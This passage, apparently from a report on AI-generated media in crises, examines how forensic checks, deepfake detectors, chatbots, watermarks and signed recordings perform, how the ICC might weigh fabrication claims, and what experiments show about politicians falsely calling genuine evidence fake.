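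The most useful evidence in these disputes often lay outside the image. An attack on two elderly people outside the presidential palace would normally lead to a police complaint, and the Paris prosecutor had none. A strike that kills a hundred children leaves a damaged school and families who know the victims' names, and the deaths on the Venezuelan speedboat left mourners in San Juan de Unare. Investigators can check this kind of evidence whether or not anyone believes the photograph, but they need access and someone both sides will listen to. In Paris, a reporter could call the prosecutor's office and most readers would accept the answer, but the officials who could have answered questions about Minab worked for a government that the exiles had distrusted for years.

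## Forensic tests, watermarks and signed recordings

Examiners can learn a good deal about a clip without visiting the place it shows, but the fastest methods are the most likely to be wrong. The most reliable methods need time, an original file or a second witness, and often none of these is available during a crisis.

### How an examiner tests a clip

An examiner normally starts by looking for the earliest copy, searching for matching frames and following reposts back to the first account. If an old copy is on the open web, this takes minutes and proves that somebody recycled the clip. Edited pictures take longer. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected AI images that had circulated in public for *WildAIGC-Bench*, and note that a small edit may come to light only days later, when a reporter finds the original or the person who made the edit explains it. In one of their examples, a photograph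 submitted as proof that a fire hazard had been cleared is missing two parked vehicles that appear in the original.

Next the examiner checks place, time and weather, comparing buildings with satellite pictures, shadows with the position of the sun, and the sky with weather records. Locating a landmark may take an hour, and a bare field several days. A mismatch shows that the caption or the picture is false. A match is weaker evidence than it used to be, because generators can animate a real photograph. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 16,056 fake clips this way for *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, giving nine generators the opening frame of real crisis footage. Such a fake starts with the right street and weather, so it could pass this check, as the Russian flag videos did.

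Several recordings of the same event are harder to fake than one, since a forger would have to make them agree from different angles. Satellite pictures and phone records can also corroborate a video. A second video may appear within an hour of an explosion in a city, but there may be none of a boat sunk at sea. Dashti notes that a video may persuade because of the corroboration around it, and that a realistic clip may be weak evidence without corroboration, source history or metadata.

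The examiner then checks the file's metadata, compression history and background noise, which can reveal edits. An hour in a laboratory may be enough to find them, but getting the original can take weeks or months, and the owner may refuse to hand it over. Messaging apps remove metadata, so missing metadata usually has an innocent explanation. Dashti advises investigators to keep the original separate from working copies and to compute its hash before anyone analyses it. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole file, and it changes if anyone alters any part.

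Examiners should run a detector last, because they need the earlier steps to interpret its score. But a detector takes seconds, so people often run one first, and in a crisis it may be the only test anyone finishes before a decision. Its error rates therefore matter a great deal.

### Detectors and compressed copies

A detector gives each clip a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a clip counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. The false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine clips flagged as fake, matters more here than the share of fakes caught, because each false positive supports a false claim of fabrication.

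Detectors often score above 97% in tests on clean files taken straight from a generator. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 real and fake clips after simulating the compression that WhatsApp, TikTok, X and three other platforms apply. They compressed the clips between one and 20 times, much as happens to widely shared footage. With each detector set to flag only 1% of genuine clips, none caught more than 15% of the fakes.

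Many detectors look for faint, fine patterns that generators leave in smooth areas such as sky or smoke, but platforms discard such detail when they compress video to save space. Before compression, WaveRep, which did best at the 1% setting, scored a fake higher than a genuine clip 93% of the time. After five rounds of compression, it did little better than chance. Compression barely affected D3, a detector that tracks changes between frames, but at its standard setting D3 flagged 44% of the genuine clips as fake.

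D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine clips with ordinary camera faults, such as repeated refocusing or grain from low light, than on other genuine clips. Phone footage of a night raid is likely to have several of these faults at once.

Processing a clip can also change the false-positive rate unpredictably. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) describes a classifier built on WaveRep's features and set to flag 5% of genuine clips. Re-encoding the clips, lowering their frame rate and resizing them raised that rate to as much as 65% in one collection, but in two other collections the final step, resizing, lowered it. Someone checking a single clip of unknown history cannot tell whether processing has made a false positive more or less likely.

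Liang and colleagues tested seven conventional detectors on footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, and these did little better than guessing. Detectors built on language models, tested in five configurations, caught 46.0% of the fakes in clean files but only 1.4% after simulated sharing, which re-encoded and shrank the clips, lowered the frame rate and added a news-style badge. Adding the badge alone to a re-encoded clip cut the share of fakes caught from 29.9% to 14.0%. The language-model detectors failed by calling almost everything real, so a "real" verdict on a shared copy is nearly worthless as evidence that a clip is authentic.

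Skyra, one of these detectors, seems to have learned to treat a clip's length as a sign of fabrication. When Liang and colleagues fixed one generator's clips at about five seconds, the share that one version of Skyra caught rose from 34% to 96%. The fakes in its training data were probably more likely than the real videos to be exactly five seconds long.

Newer detectors may handle compression better. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) presents one that, under the strongest video compression tested, still ranked fakes above genuine clips more than 92% of the time on average. But the developers compressed each clip only once, and a ranking score does not measure how many genuine clips the detector would flag at a given setting. The 1% test that Liu and colleagues used is closer to what an examiner needs to know.

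### People and chatbots as judges

Viewers are no more reliable. In a study by Liang and colleagues, twenty reviewers judged clips without knowing their source. They called genuine crisis footage AI-generated 22.8% of the time and spotted 60.3% of the fakes. They spotted only 40.7% of the clips made by Seedance 2.0, one of the best generators. For 633 of the fakes, all five reviewers who saw the clip judged it real.

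Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips. Participants flagged about a third of the genuine clips as fake and caught fewer than half of the fakes. The specialists did no better than the students, though 13 specialists and 22 clips are too few to say much about expertise.

Other recent tests also found that people struggle to spot the newest fakes. In *DF26* (2026), viewers recognised 73% to 76% of genuine clips in every collection, but they identified only 52.6% of fakes in the newest collection, compared with 70% or more in two earlier ones. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged clips, some of them made with Google's Veo 3. They were right 60% of the time and often mistook natural landscapes for AI. People do no better with still pictures, and *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025)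 reports 54% accuracy among 165 users.

People in these experiments know that some clips are fake and are looking for them, so they are probably more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed. Their situation is closer to that of a citizen whose government has just called a video fake.

Viewers are much better at spotting a human impostor than a face-swapped video. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed people genuine videos of celebrities, face-swapped ones and videos of real look-alikes. Participants identified 95% of the look-alikes but accepted 27% of the face-swapped clips as genuine, and 32% when the face was familiar. Their brain activity and eye movements did not differ significantly between real and face-swapped videos, so there was no sign that they noticed the fakes unconsciously. Rumours claimed that doubles had replaced Bongo and Hemedti.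 If this result carries over to politicians, viewers would probably have noticed.

Viewers also trust a genuine recording less when the copy is damaged. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) laid a faint, slightly mistimed duplicate over a genuine talk about viruses. Viewers rated the distorted version less credible, although the speaker and the words were the same. Compression can thus make an authentic clip both harder for software to assess and less believable to viewers.

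Anyone can now ask a chatbot whether a video is fake, as Venezuela's communications minister did with the boat video, but the answer is poor evidence. Liang and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on fake and genuine clips, for which guessing scores 50%. The best model they tried, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 63%. GPT-5.5 called nearly every clip real and caught fewer than 5% of the fakes. One small Qwen model flagged 20% of the fakes when asked for a simple verdict and 98% when asked for a diagnosis, so a user could get the answer they wanted by rephrasing the question.

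Chatbots did much better with still pictures. Yu and colleagues tested 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects:

- Ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and flagged 12% of the genuine photographs.
- Six language models specialised for forensic work caught 39% and flagged 18%. One of them, FakeVLM, flagged half of the genuine photographs.
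- Eight general-purpose models caught 52% and flagged 6%. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% and flagged 1.6%.

Some of this success comes from general knowledge. Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign in flames partly because it had information that the sign survived the wildfire. On the first day of a crisis, that kind of fact is still in dispute, and a model that relies on news reports can only repeat one side's account. Captions and other material around a picture also help. When Yu and colleagues cropped this material away, Gemini's success rate on the affected fakes fell from 78% to 60%, and GPT-5.6's fell from 62% to 34%.

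Chatbot verdicts also come with explanations, which make them easier to quote than a detector's score. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (2025), which tested older models, reports that Gemini's explanations tended to be overconfident even when wrong, and that ChatGPT sometimes labeled real images as fake.

### Why one test leaves two sides apart

Suppose a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine clips, and it flags a disputed clip. A viewer who initially thought there was a 5% chance the clip was fake would expect 1,000 such clips to include 50 fakes, 45 of them flagged, and 950 genuine clips, 95 of them flagged. Of the 140 flagged clips, 45 are fake, so she should now put the chance at 32%. A viewer who started at 50% would expect 450 flagged fakes and 50 flagged genuine clips, so he should now put the chance at 90%.

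Both reasoned correctly from the same detector result, but she still thinks the clip is probably genuine, and he is nearly sure it is fake. Their estimates of the chance that it is fake were 45 percentage points apart before the test and are now 58 apart. If the detector had cleared the clip, her estimate would have dropped to 0.6% and his to 10%.

A second test would bring them closer, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. In that case, if another detector of the same quality also flagged the clip, she would reach 81% and he would reach 99%. Real detectors often make the same mistakes because they look for similar traces in the same damaged copy. On 37% of the AI images that Yu and colleagues collected, at least three quarters of the detectors they tried classified the image as real.

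Detectors in actual use rarely achieve 90% and 10%. The table applies the same arithmetic to measured error rates.

| Source of the flag | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Viewer who began at 5% | Viewer who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 10% | 32% | 90% |
| D3, on shared video (Liu and colleagues) | 74% | 44% | 8% | 63% |
| WaveRep, set to 1% false positives (Liu and colleagues) | 14% | 1% | 43% | 93% |
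| Human reviewers, on crisis video (Liang and colleagues) | 60% | 23% | 12% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, on news images (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 67% | 97% |

A flag from D3, or a friend's opinion that a clip looks fake, should barely change the mind of someone who trusted the clip. A flag from WaveRep is much stronger evidence, but WaveRep would miss 86 fakes in 100. Gemini's flag is the strongest evidence, but Gemini was tested on images that somebody had already exposed as fake, and a new image in a crisis would probably be harder to detect.

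Viewers' initial estimates of the chance that an item is fabricated usually depend on what they think of the source. For a photograph from the foreign ministry in Tehran, an Iranian exile may reasonably start at 50% and a resident of Minab at 1%. Only evidence that a genuine item would almost never produce can bring them both to the same answer.

### Watermarks

A watermark can be stronger evidence of AI generation than a detector's score. On 17 November 2026, after Ukraine attacked the Kerch Strait Bridge in Crimea, a video on X seemed to show a large part of the bridge lying in the water. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026) reported the same day that a detector put the chance that the video was AI-generated at 98.6%, and that Google's checking tool found the company's SynthID watermark. The detector's score is hard to weigh because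 its error rate on clips like this one is unknown, but an untouched recording should almost never carry Google's watermark.

Finding no mark shows very little. Suppose that 40% of the fakes in circulation carry a readable mark and no genuine clips do. If an examiner finds a mark, both viewers in the worked example should be almost certain the clip is fake. If he finds none, the viewer who began with a 5% estimate that it was fake should drop to 3%, and the one who began at 50% only to 38%. A forger who expects a check can choose a generator that leaves no mark, and four of the nine generators that Liang and colleagues used were open-source models that people can run and alter themselves.

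The mark also does not prove that an image or video is fake. Google's tool reported that AI had "made or edited" the bridge video, and a genuine photograph sharpened with an AI tool can carry the same mark. Yu and colleagues describe a picture of a hospital arrival whose post disclosed AI enhancement. Investigators found a watermark in it. Someone could make an authentic video look fake by running it through a generator and pointing to the mark on the new copy. An examiner would need an earlier, unmarked copy to show what had happened.

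A watermark can show that AI generated a clip, but not whether the event in it happened. AI generated the clip of the attack on the Kerch bridge, but the attack was real, and Ukraine's security service said it had destroyed an arch and the road span beneath it. A Russian official who said only that AI had made the clip would have been telling the truth.

Reading a watermark generally requires a tool from the company that created it. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that Google controls access to the interface that lets other software check for its watermark, SynthID. This arrangement suits fact-checkers in London, but a government at war with the United States could easily refuse to trust a result from an American company.

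### How a signed recording works

Watermarks mark fakes, whereas signatures are meant to vouch for genuine recordings. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and software often shows its records to users as "Content Credentials". The process has five steps:

1. A camera or phone makes a recording and computes a hash of it.
2. It writes a manifest, a small record that contains the hash and statements such as the time, the device and whether AI produced any of the content.
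3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. A matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not create one.
4. If someone edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software records the edit and signs again.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and looks up whether the signer is on a list of trusted ones.

If anyone changes the file without recording the change, the hashes will not match. However, someone can still remove the manifest, which leaves an ordinary unsigned recording.

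### What happens to recordings without a signature

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a simple model to work out how signing would change the liar's dividend. They consider an unsigned political recording that has passed a detector, and ask how likely it is to be genuine. The answer depends on four quantities:

- π, the share of recordings in circulation that are synthetic
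- c, the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature
- s, the share of synthetic recordings that the detector flags
- f, the share of genuine recordings that it flags

Genuine recordings that are unsigned and pass the detector make up a share G = (1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) of everything in circulation. Synthetic recordings that pass make up a share F = π(1 − s). The chance that the recording is genuine is then

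G / (G + F)

and its deniability, the chance that a viewer should give to a claim that it is fake, is one minus this.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 recordings, 300 are synthetic, and a detector flags 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine recordings. If none are signed, 665 genuine recordings and 30 fakes pass, so a recording that passes is 96% likely to be genuine. If 90% of the genuine recordings carry signatures, only about 67 unsigned genuine recordings pass, alongside the same 30 fakes, and an unsigned recording that passes is only 69% likely to be genuine. Its deniability, or the chance that it is fake, has risen from 4% to 31%, even though the fakes and the detector are the same. Signed recordings have zero deniability because the model assumes that nobody can forge a signature.

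Darapaneni and colleagues think signing is supposed to work this way. Once most honest recordings are signed, a missing signature counts as evidence against a recording, so campaigns will sign whatever they want people to believe.

Their detector is better than those in recent tests. WaveRep flagged 14% of fakes and 1% of genuine clips among shared videos. At those rates, an unsigned recording that passes the detector is 73% likely to be genuine if nobody signs recordings, and 21% likely if 90% of people do. If 90% sign but a bystander's phone does not, a viewer who knows only that her real video is unsigned and passed the detector should put the chance that it is fake at 79%.

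That conclusion follows only if viewers use the right value of c. It might be 90% for news agencies and party press offices, but it could be near zero for people filming a massacre on old phones, and viewers could then infer almost nothing from a missing signature. Someone used to signed press photographs might expect a signature from a bystander too and reject a genuine video. Leaked recordings raise the same problem, since a person who secretly records a minister has good reason not to attach their identity to the file.

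Darapaneni and colleagues point out two further simplifications in the model. It assumes that viewers update their beliefs, but the group reads the research as showing that most voters do not. It also treats the number of fakes as given, although campaigns and platforms influence it.

### What a signature cannot show, and who uses one

A valid signature shows where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since. Dashti stresses that it does not show that the signer or the device is trustworthy, or that the event happened as the recording suggests. Soldiers can stage a scene in front of a signing camera. Someone might also point such a camera at a screen playing a fake, unless the device can detect this.

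States can also sign their own footage. If Netanyahu's office had signed the café video, the signature would have shown that the file came from his office, which nobody doubted, and what date the office's device recorded. Viewers who thought the office was hiding his death would have had no more reason to believe that date than the one on the café's screen. A signature from a visiting news agency would have been stronger evidence, because the agency's reputation did not depend on his being alive. Signing therefore lets viewers extend their trust in an organisation to its files, but it gives them no reason to trust an organisation they already disbelieve.

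Many of the people whose footage matters most have no device that signs recordings. Some who do would be wise to turn signing off if a record of the phone, time and place could lead the police to them.

Adoption is still patchy. Darapaneni and colleagues report that camera makers, editing tools and some platforms support C2PA, but few recordings carry its manifests, and WhatsApp strips metadata by default. The UK report finds that the public does not widely understand or use such tools. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites an OpenAI page on the Content Credentials and SynthID marks in the company's output.

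Laws have mostly focused on marking fakes. Since 20 February 2026, India has required platforms to label synthetic content and embed permanent markers in it. Since August, the EU's AI Act has required people who deploy deepfakes to disclose them, and generators already on the market must mark their output from December. These rules are meant to reduce π, the model's share of undisclosed fakes. They do little to raise c, which depends on phone makers and on whether platforms keep manifests intact when they compress files. Darapaneni and colleagues think signing would do more than labelling where fakes are common.

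### How international courts handle the doubt

Courts have more time than commanders, and they have rules about who must prove what. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the court's statute forbids judges to shift any of that burden to the accused. An accused person who calls a video fake therefore does not have to prove it.

Doubt about one video is also different from reasonable doubt about guilt. Judges can find a video unreliable and still convict on other evidence.

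Dashti's untried proposal for handling claims of AI fabrication has three stages. First, the party that offers a video explains where it came from and how investigators collected and kept it, and discloses any watermark, manifest or known AI editing. He would require more information about a lone recording of an order to kill than about a background picture. The party that objects must then give a concrete reason for doubt. If it does, the judges finally decide how closely to examine the video. They can order the party that offered it to hand over the original, appoint an expert, ask for corroboration, give the video less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

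Dashti would not accept a screenshot of a detector's score alone, or a missing signature, as a concrete reason to suspect fabrication. He treats a missing signature as neutral for older, reposted or conflict-zone footage. A visible anomaly could be enough. The Venezuelan minister's chatbot exchange would probably have failed this standard, because the features it listed were normal in compressed military footage. The Russian defence ministry's objections to the flag video from Kostiantynivka, which described particular movements and closed mouths, might have justified a closer look.

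If a party relies on a detector, Dashti wants the judges to ask which file the examiner tested, which version and threshold the examiner used, how often the detector errs on comparable compressed footage, and whether someone else can reproduce the result. Tests by Liu and colleagues suggest that few current detectors would satisfy the judges on these points for a video that had passed through several platforms.

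A defence lawyer could object that having to give reasons is a burden. Dashti replies that the accused has to state a reason but need not prove it, and compares this with the ICC's rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi. He accepts that the requirement would become unfair if an accused had to hire an expert before the judges would listen. When the prosecution holds the original file, he says the judges should consider ordering its disclosure before dismissing an objection as too vague.

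The standard also depends on the stage of the case. To confirm charges, judges need only substantial grounds to believe that the person committed the crime. Dashti would require less scrutiny of a video at that stage than at trial, and less still for an arrest warrant. Social media videos of alleged executions were central evidence in the warrant the court issued in 2017 for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli.

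Under these rules, judges must acquit if doubt about guilt remains at the end of a trial, because the court's founders considered a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. Officers who must decide whether a president is alive, or whether an enemy has bombed a school, have no agreed rule for handling doubt, and a mistake in either direction could get people killed.

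## How audiences respond: experiments, surveys and comment studies

Unlike judges at the ICC, voters, soldiers and social media users have no rules for handling doubt about a video, and Chesney and Citron expected false denials to sway enough of them to matter. Two research teams have tested that prediction. Each showed people evidence of a real incident that embarrassed a politician, then varied the politician's response. In the United States, claiming the evidence was fabricated helped politicians against written reports but mostly failed against video. In Germany, it worked against video too.

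### Five experiments in the United States

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022 after a pilot in August 2020. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals, each involving a politician's remark that could seem insensitive or embarrassing. The politicians were two Democrats, Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, and two Republicans, Tim James and Todd Akin. The researchers chose former politicians to avoid affecting anyone's vote. Of the participants, 11,820 read about the remark and 3,467 watched a clip of it.

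Some participants then read a response from the politician. The team wrote these responses itself and explained this at the end. It modelled them on two strategies that real politicians have used:

- Spreading uncertainty. The politician says that nobody can tell what is true any more. In the version that Williamson quotes in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, a summary for the research network EGAP, he says "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". One of the models was Syria's president Bashar al-Assad, who dismissed an Amnesty International report by saying "You can forge anything these days".
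- Rallying supporters. The politician blames his opponents, who "would say anything to hurt me", and says his supporters know who is on their side.

The politician told participants who had read about the scandal, in effect, that the story was false and misleading, and told those who had watched the clip that it was a deepfake. In four of the five studies, the comparison group heard nothing from the politician. Study 3 used an apology and a plain denial for comparison instead. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, whether they believed the story, and whether they trusted the media.

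The table shows the change in support for the politician in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Study | Evidence | Compared with | Spreading uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2021) | Text | Silence | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| 1 (February 2021) | Video | Silence | No clear gain | No clear gain |
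| 3 (October 2021) | Text | Apology | +0.10 | Not tested |
| 4 (November 2022) | Text | Silence | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| 4 (November 2022) | Video | Silence | No clear gain | +0.14 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 pooled | Text | Silence | +0.17 | +0.21 |

In Study 1, 44% of people who read about a scandal and heard nothing from the politician said they would not support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Much of that difference came from hostility softening, as members of the opposing party moved, on average, from strongly disagreeing that they would support him to disagreeing. The rallying message raised support by 0.28 in the politician's own party. It also raised support by 0.17 in the opposing party, which is surprising because the message attacks that party.

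Chesney and Citron argued that public awareness of fakes gives liars a new advantage, so the comparison with a plain denial matters most for their theory. In Study 3, a politician who blamed misinformation did better than one who apologised, but his lead over one who simply denied the story was 0.06, which could easily be chance. The experiments therefore show that lying works better than apologising, at least in the first few minutes, but not whether mentioning fakes makes a lie more effective. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may themselves work better now than they once did, but they could not test this.

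It is also unclear how much the claims changed people's beliefs. In Studies 1, 2 and 4, readers who saw a claim of misinformation believed the story about as much as those who did not. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in Study 5 they asked whether the politician had "really said" the words. Belief then fell from 44% to 36% after the uncertainty message and to 35% after the rallying one. Trust in the media did not fall when the politician claimed misinformation instead of staying silent.

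The claims may have done so little against video because people find video harder to doubt than text, as the team had expected. The difference in wording may also have mattered, since calling a written story false requires only that a reporter got it wrong, while calling a video a deepfake requires that someone forged it. The rallying message did work against video in Study 4, which repeated Study 1 after 21 months. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. But Study 4 also directly followed the midterm elections and drew on a different pool of volunteers, so the change can't be attributed to awareness alone.

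Williamson cautions that all this took place before generative AI became popular. The finding that the uncertainty message failed against video is therefore the result least likely to still hold. Most Americans had seen few fakes in 2021, and those were crude, but a viewer in late 2026 has probably seen many convincing ones.

### What a fact-check did

In Study 2, some of the people who read the uncertainty message also read a statement, supposedly from a non-partisan fact-checking organisation, that the politician had made the comments as reported. *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* reports that the politician's gain fell from 0.08 to roughly zero.

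This is encouraging but weak evidence. The gain of 0.08 was only borderline significant to begin with, so the fact-check had little to remove. Participants read the fact-check straight after the denial, and the politician had no chance to answer. Few people care much about a remark by a retired politician, so participants had little reason to resist the correction. In ordinary life, a reader has to look for a fact-check or happen to see one, and fewer than 2% of participants clicked on the links the team offered at the end about spotting fake news and deepfakes.

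A fact-checker also needs an audience that accepts it as neutral. For the American participants, the fact-checker was an unnamed non-partisan body that they had no reason to suspect. Sudanese fact-checkers told Mohamed that people often accuse them of bias and that their reports reach fewer people than the fakes do. She cites research in which debunking worked on people who held a belief weakly or moderately, but not on those who held it strongly.

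### The German experiment

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that video resists false denials. Early in 2024 they showed German volunteers a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk.

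Half the participants then read a statement in which the politician called the video a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. The researchers had invented both texts. Of the 226 people who finished, the team analysed 182 after dropping those who had answered carelessly. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7, and rated whether the video was manipulated from 1 ("not technically manipulated") through 4 ("undecided") to 7 ("technically manipulated").

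| Rating | Politician | After deepfake claim | After apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability | Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 |
| Leadership ability | Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 |
| Video seems manipulated | Phelan | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Video seems manipulated | Comey | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The gap in leadership ratings was about one standard deviation. In the American text study that also used an apology for comparison, the gap in support was a tenth of that. Trust in the media did not differ between the two German groups. People who thought the video was manipulated trusted the media somewhat less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20), and their distrust could just as well have caused their suspicion of the video as resulted from it.

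Oddly, the apology group still rated Phelan's video 4.09 for manipulation, slightly on the suspicious side of "undecided", even though he had apparently admitted everything. The team had given participants a definition of deepfakes just before asking, which may have caused some of the doubt. Slurred speech could also look or sound like a technical fault.

Grohmann and colleagues estimated that viewers' belief that the video was manipulated accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point leadership gain, or about a sixth. The rest had other causes. An apology, for example, confirms that the politician was drunk at work, and viewers could rate him lower for that without thinking about AI.

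### Why the two teams got different results

The studies differ most obviously in their comparison groups. The German study has no group that heard nothing, so its result could mean that the claim raised ratings or that the apology lowered them. The American video study had a silent group but no apology group. In the American text studies, the uncertainty message beat silence by 0.17 and an apology by 0.10, so the apology seems to have done slightly better than silence, if anything. To explain the German result, an apology would have to hurt a drunk politician much more than one who said something offensive. That is plausible, since a person can take back a remark, and drunkenness in the chair bears directly on competence.

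Familiarity may matter too. Grohmann and colleagues note that participants found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and people tend to believe what they have seen before. They chose American politicians for a German audience partly to avoid this. The German design is closer to a crisis in this way, since footage of a new strike or a missing president is also unfamiliar on the day it appears. But it is further from a crisis in another way, because the viewers had never heard of the person on screen and had no vote or party at stake. Nearly two thirds of them were also students.

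The remaining difference is timing. By early 2024, good image generators were in wide use and newspapers were full of warnings about deepfakes in elections and wars. Nobody has yet separated these explanations by showing comparable people the same clips with each of the three responses (silence, an apology and a deepfake claim). For now, the safest reading is that a false deepfake claim about a genuine video can work on people who know nothing else about the person in it. It is less certain how often the claim works on people who already know something about that person.

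If people dismiss most claims that a video is a deepfake, honest victims suffer too. Schiff and colleagues write that a politician who really is the target of a deepfake may find "no truth-teller's dividend either".

### Comments and a survey in Sudan

The experiments used invented denials. Mohamed studied responses to a real one, in which the politician Mubarak Ardol said AI had fabricated his leaked conversation, and compared them with responses to a fabricated recording of the army chief al-Burhan that Jonny Gould posted. She labelled the most-liked comments on X under each post by hand.

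| | Ardol's claim that AI made a real recording | Gould's post of an AI-made recording |
|---|---|---|
| Comments analysed | 105 | 106 |
| Distrusted the post | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Trusted the post | 1.9% | 9.4% |

People who distrusted Ardol thought the recording was real, but those who distrusted Gould could be doubting the audio, the caption or Gould himself. Of the reasons Mohamed found under Gould's post, 37% concerned his motives and reputation, 19% were factual objections (for example, that al-Burhan does not lead the Muslim Brotherhood), and only 10% concerned fakery or AI.

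Another 16% came from people who seem to have accepted the fake audio as real and objected only to how Gould described it. One argued that the buildings al-Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so it was better for the army to use them. Commenters like this one were defending an order he never gave, when they could have helped their side by correctly calling the audio fake. Partisans evidently don't claim AI fabrication every time it would benefit them.

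Under Ardol's post, 35% of the reasons were arguments that AI could not have made the recording, and 23% were demands that he stand by his words. A few people mocked him as too unimportant to fake.

Ardol gained almost nothing from a tactic that measurably helped American politicians, but the results don't really conflict because the studies measured different groups. The American study included people who didn't care. Mohamed's used comments, which come only from people who feel strongly enough to write, and she selected the ones with the most likes. Readers whom Ardol persuaded had little reason to reply. Mohamed also excluded comments with profanity, and X's algorithm had already determined who saw the posts. The 91.4% figure therefore describes popular comments under one post and doesn't estimate what Sudanese people thought.

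Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour that Hemedti was dead. Of 378 respondents who had since seen a video of him, 52.6% believed it was real and the other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure. Mohamed doesn't separate those who distrusted the video from those who were unsure. The difference matters because someone who is sure Hemedti is dead might expect his army to collapse, whereas someone who is unsure might wait.

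In the same survey, a third of 557 respondents said they had been happy to hear of his death. Mohamed attributes the rumour's success to motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by what they would like to be true. Her evidence fits that explanation, but a proper test would need to check whether the people who were glad were also the ones who doubted the video. The American data partly conflict with it, since claims of misinformation also raised support among independents and members of the opposing party, who had no obvious wish to believe them.

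### War images and AI labels

*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023) analyses tweets about the war in Ukraine and describes itself as the first study of deepfakes in an active war. Most of the fakes it covered were jokes or satire. A fake video of President Zelenskyy surrendering was of poor quality, but hackers had put it on the website of a reputable Ukrainian news outlet, so the usual advice to rely on trusted sources would not have protected readers. The study also criticises governments and newspapers for calling a manipulation a deepfake before anyone knows how it was made, and cites a video call with a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, as an example.

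No experiment seems to have tested a government's false fabrication claim against genuine war footage. The closest study is *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), which used images related to the US war with Iran. Fifteen Americans browsed a mock social media feed containing authentic, AI-altered and fully AI-generated images, with labels and records of how creators had used AI. They then rated examples for credibility from 1 to 5. The authentic example scored 4.27, the altered one 2.33 and the generated one 1.53.

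The study's 15 viewers did not doubt everything, even in a feed full of AI-generated content, but they had labels. In a test before the study, without labels, only five of them recognised an AI-generated satellite image. The examples also differed in subject, so the scores don't measure the effect of AI alone. Ten of the 15 were Democrats and 12 wanted lower military spending, which could affect how they judged pictures of an American war.

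One viewer said the AI editing of a gravesite picture made them trust the post a bit less because it seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary". The edits were meant to enhance the photograph, but they gave sceptics a truthful reason to call it AI-altered. Another viewer asked what would happen if "real content" were "mistaken as AI". LeeYouk did not test that. Every AI image in the feed was one that the study's detector had correctly flagged, and participants never saw an authentic war photograph wrongly flagged as AI.

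Accurate AI labels on images can mislead people about the events the images illustrate. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,354 people in April 2025, which paired human-made and AI-made images with true and false claims. According to LeeYouk's summary, labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI images. They also made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Viewers seem to have treated the label as evidence of whether the claim was true. A ministry that correctly identifies a picture of a bombing as AI-made might benefit from the same confusion, even if the bombing happened.

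People may also forget what a label said. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, showed 204 people about 50 short clips of President Biden, each labelled as real or fake. Participants later recalled the status of 93.8% of the fakes correctly but only 84.2% of the genuine clips, misremembering the rest as fake. Some of the fake statements were outlandish, which would have made them easier to remember as fakes. Participants who disliked Biden recalled the labels more accurately than those who liked him. The team attributes this to people examining a message more carefully when they distrust its source. Many of the Sudanese commenters, by contrast, treated their distrust of the source as enough reason to reject the message.

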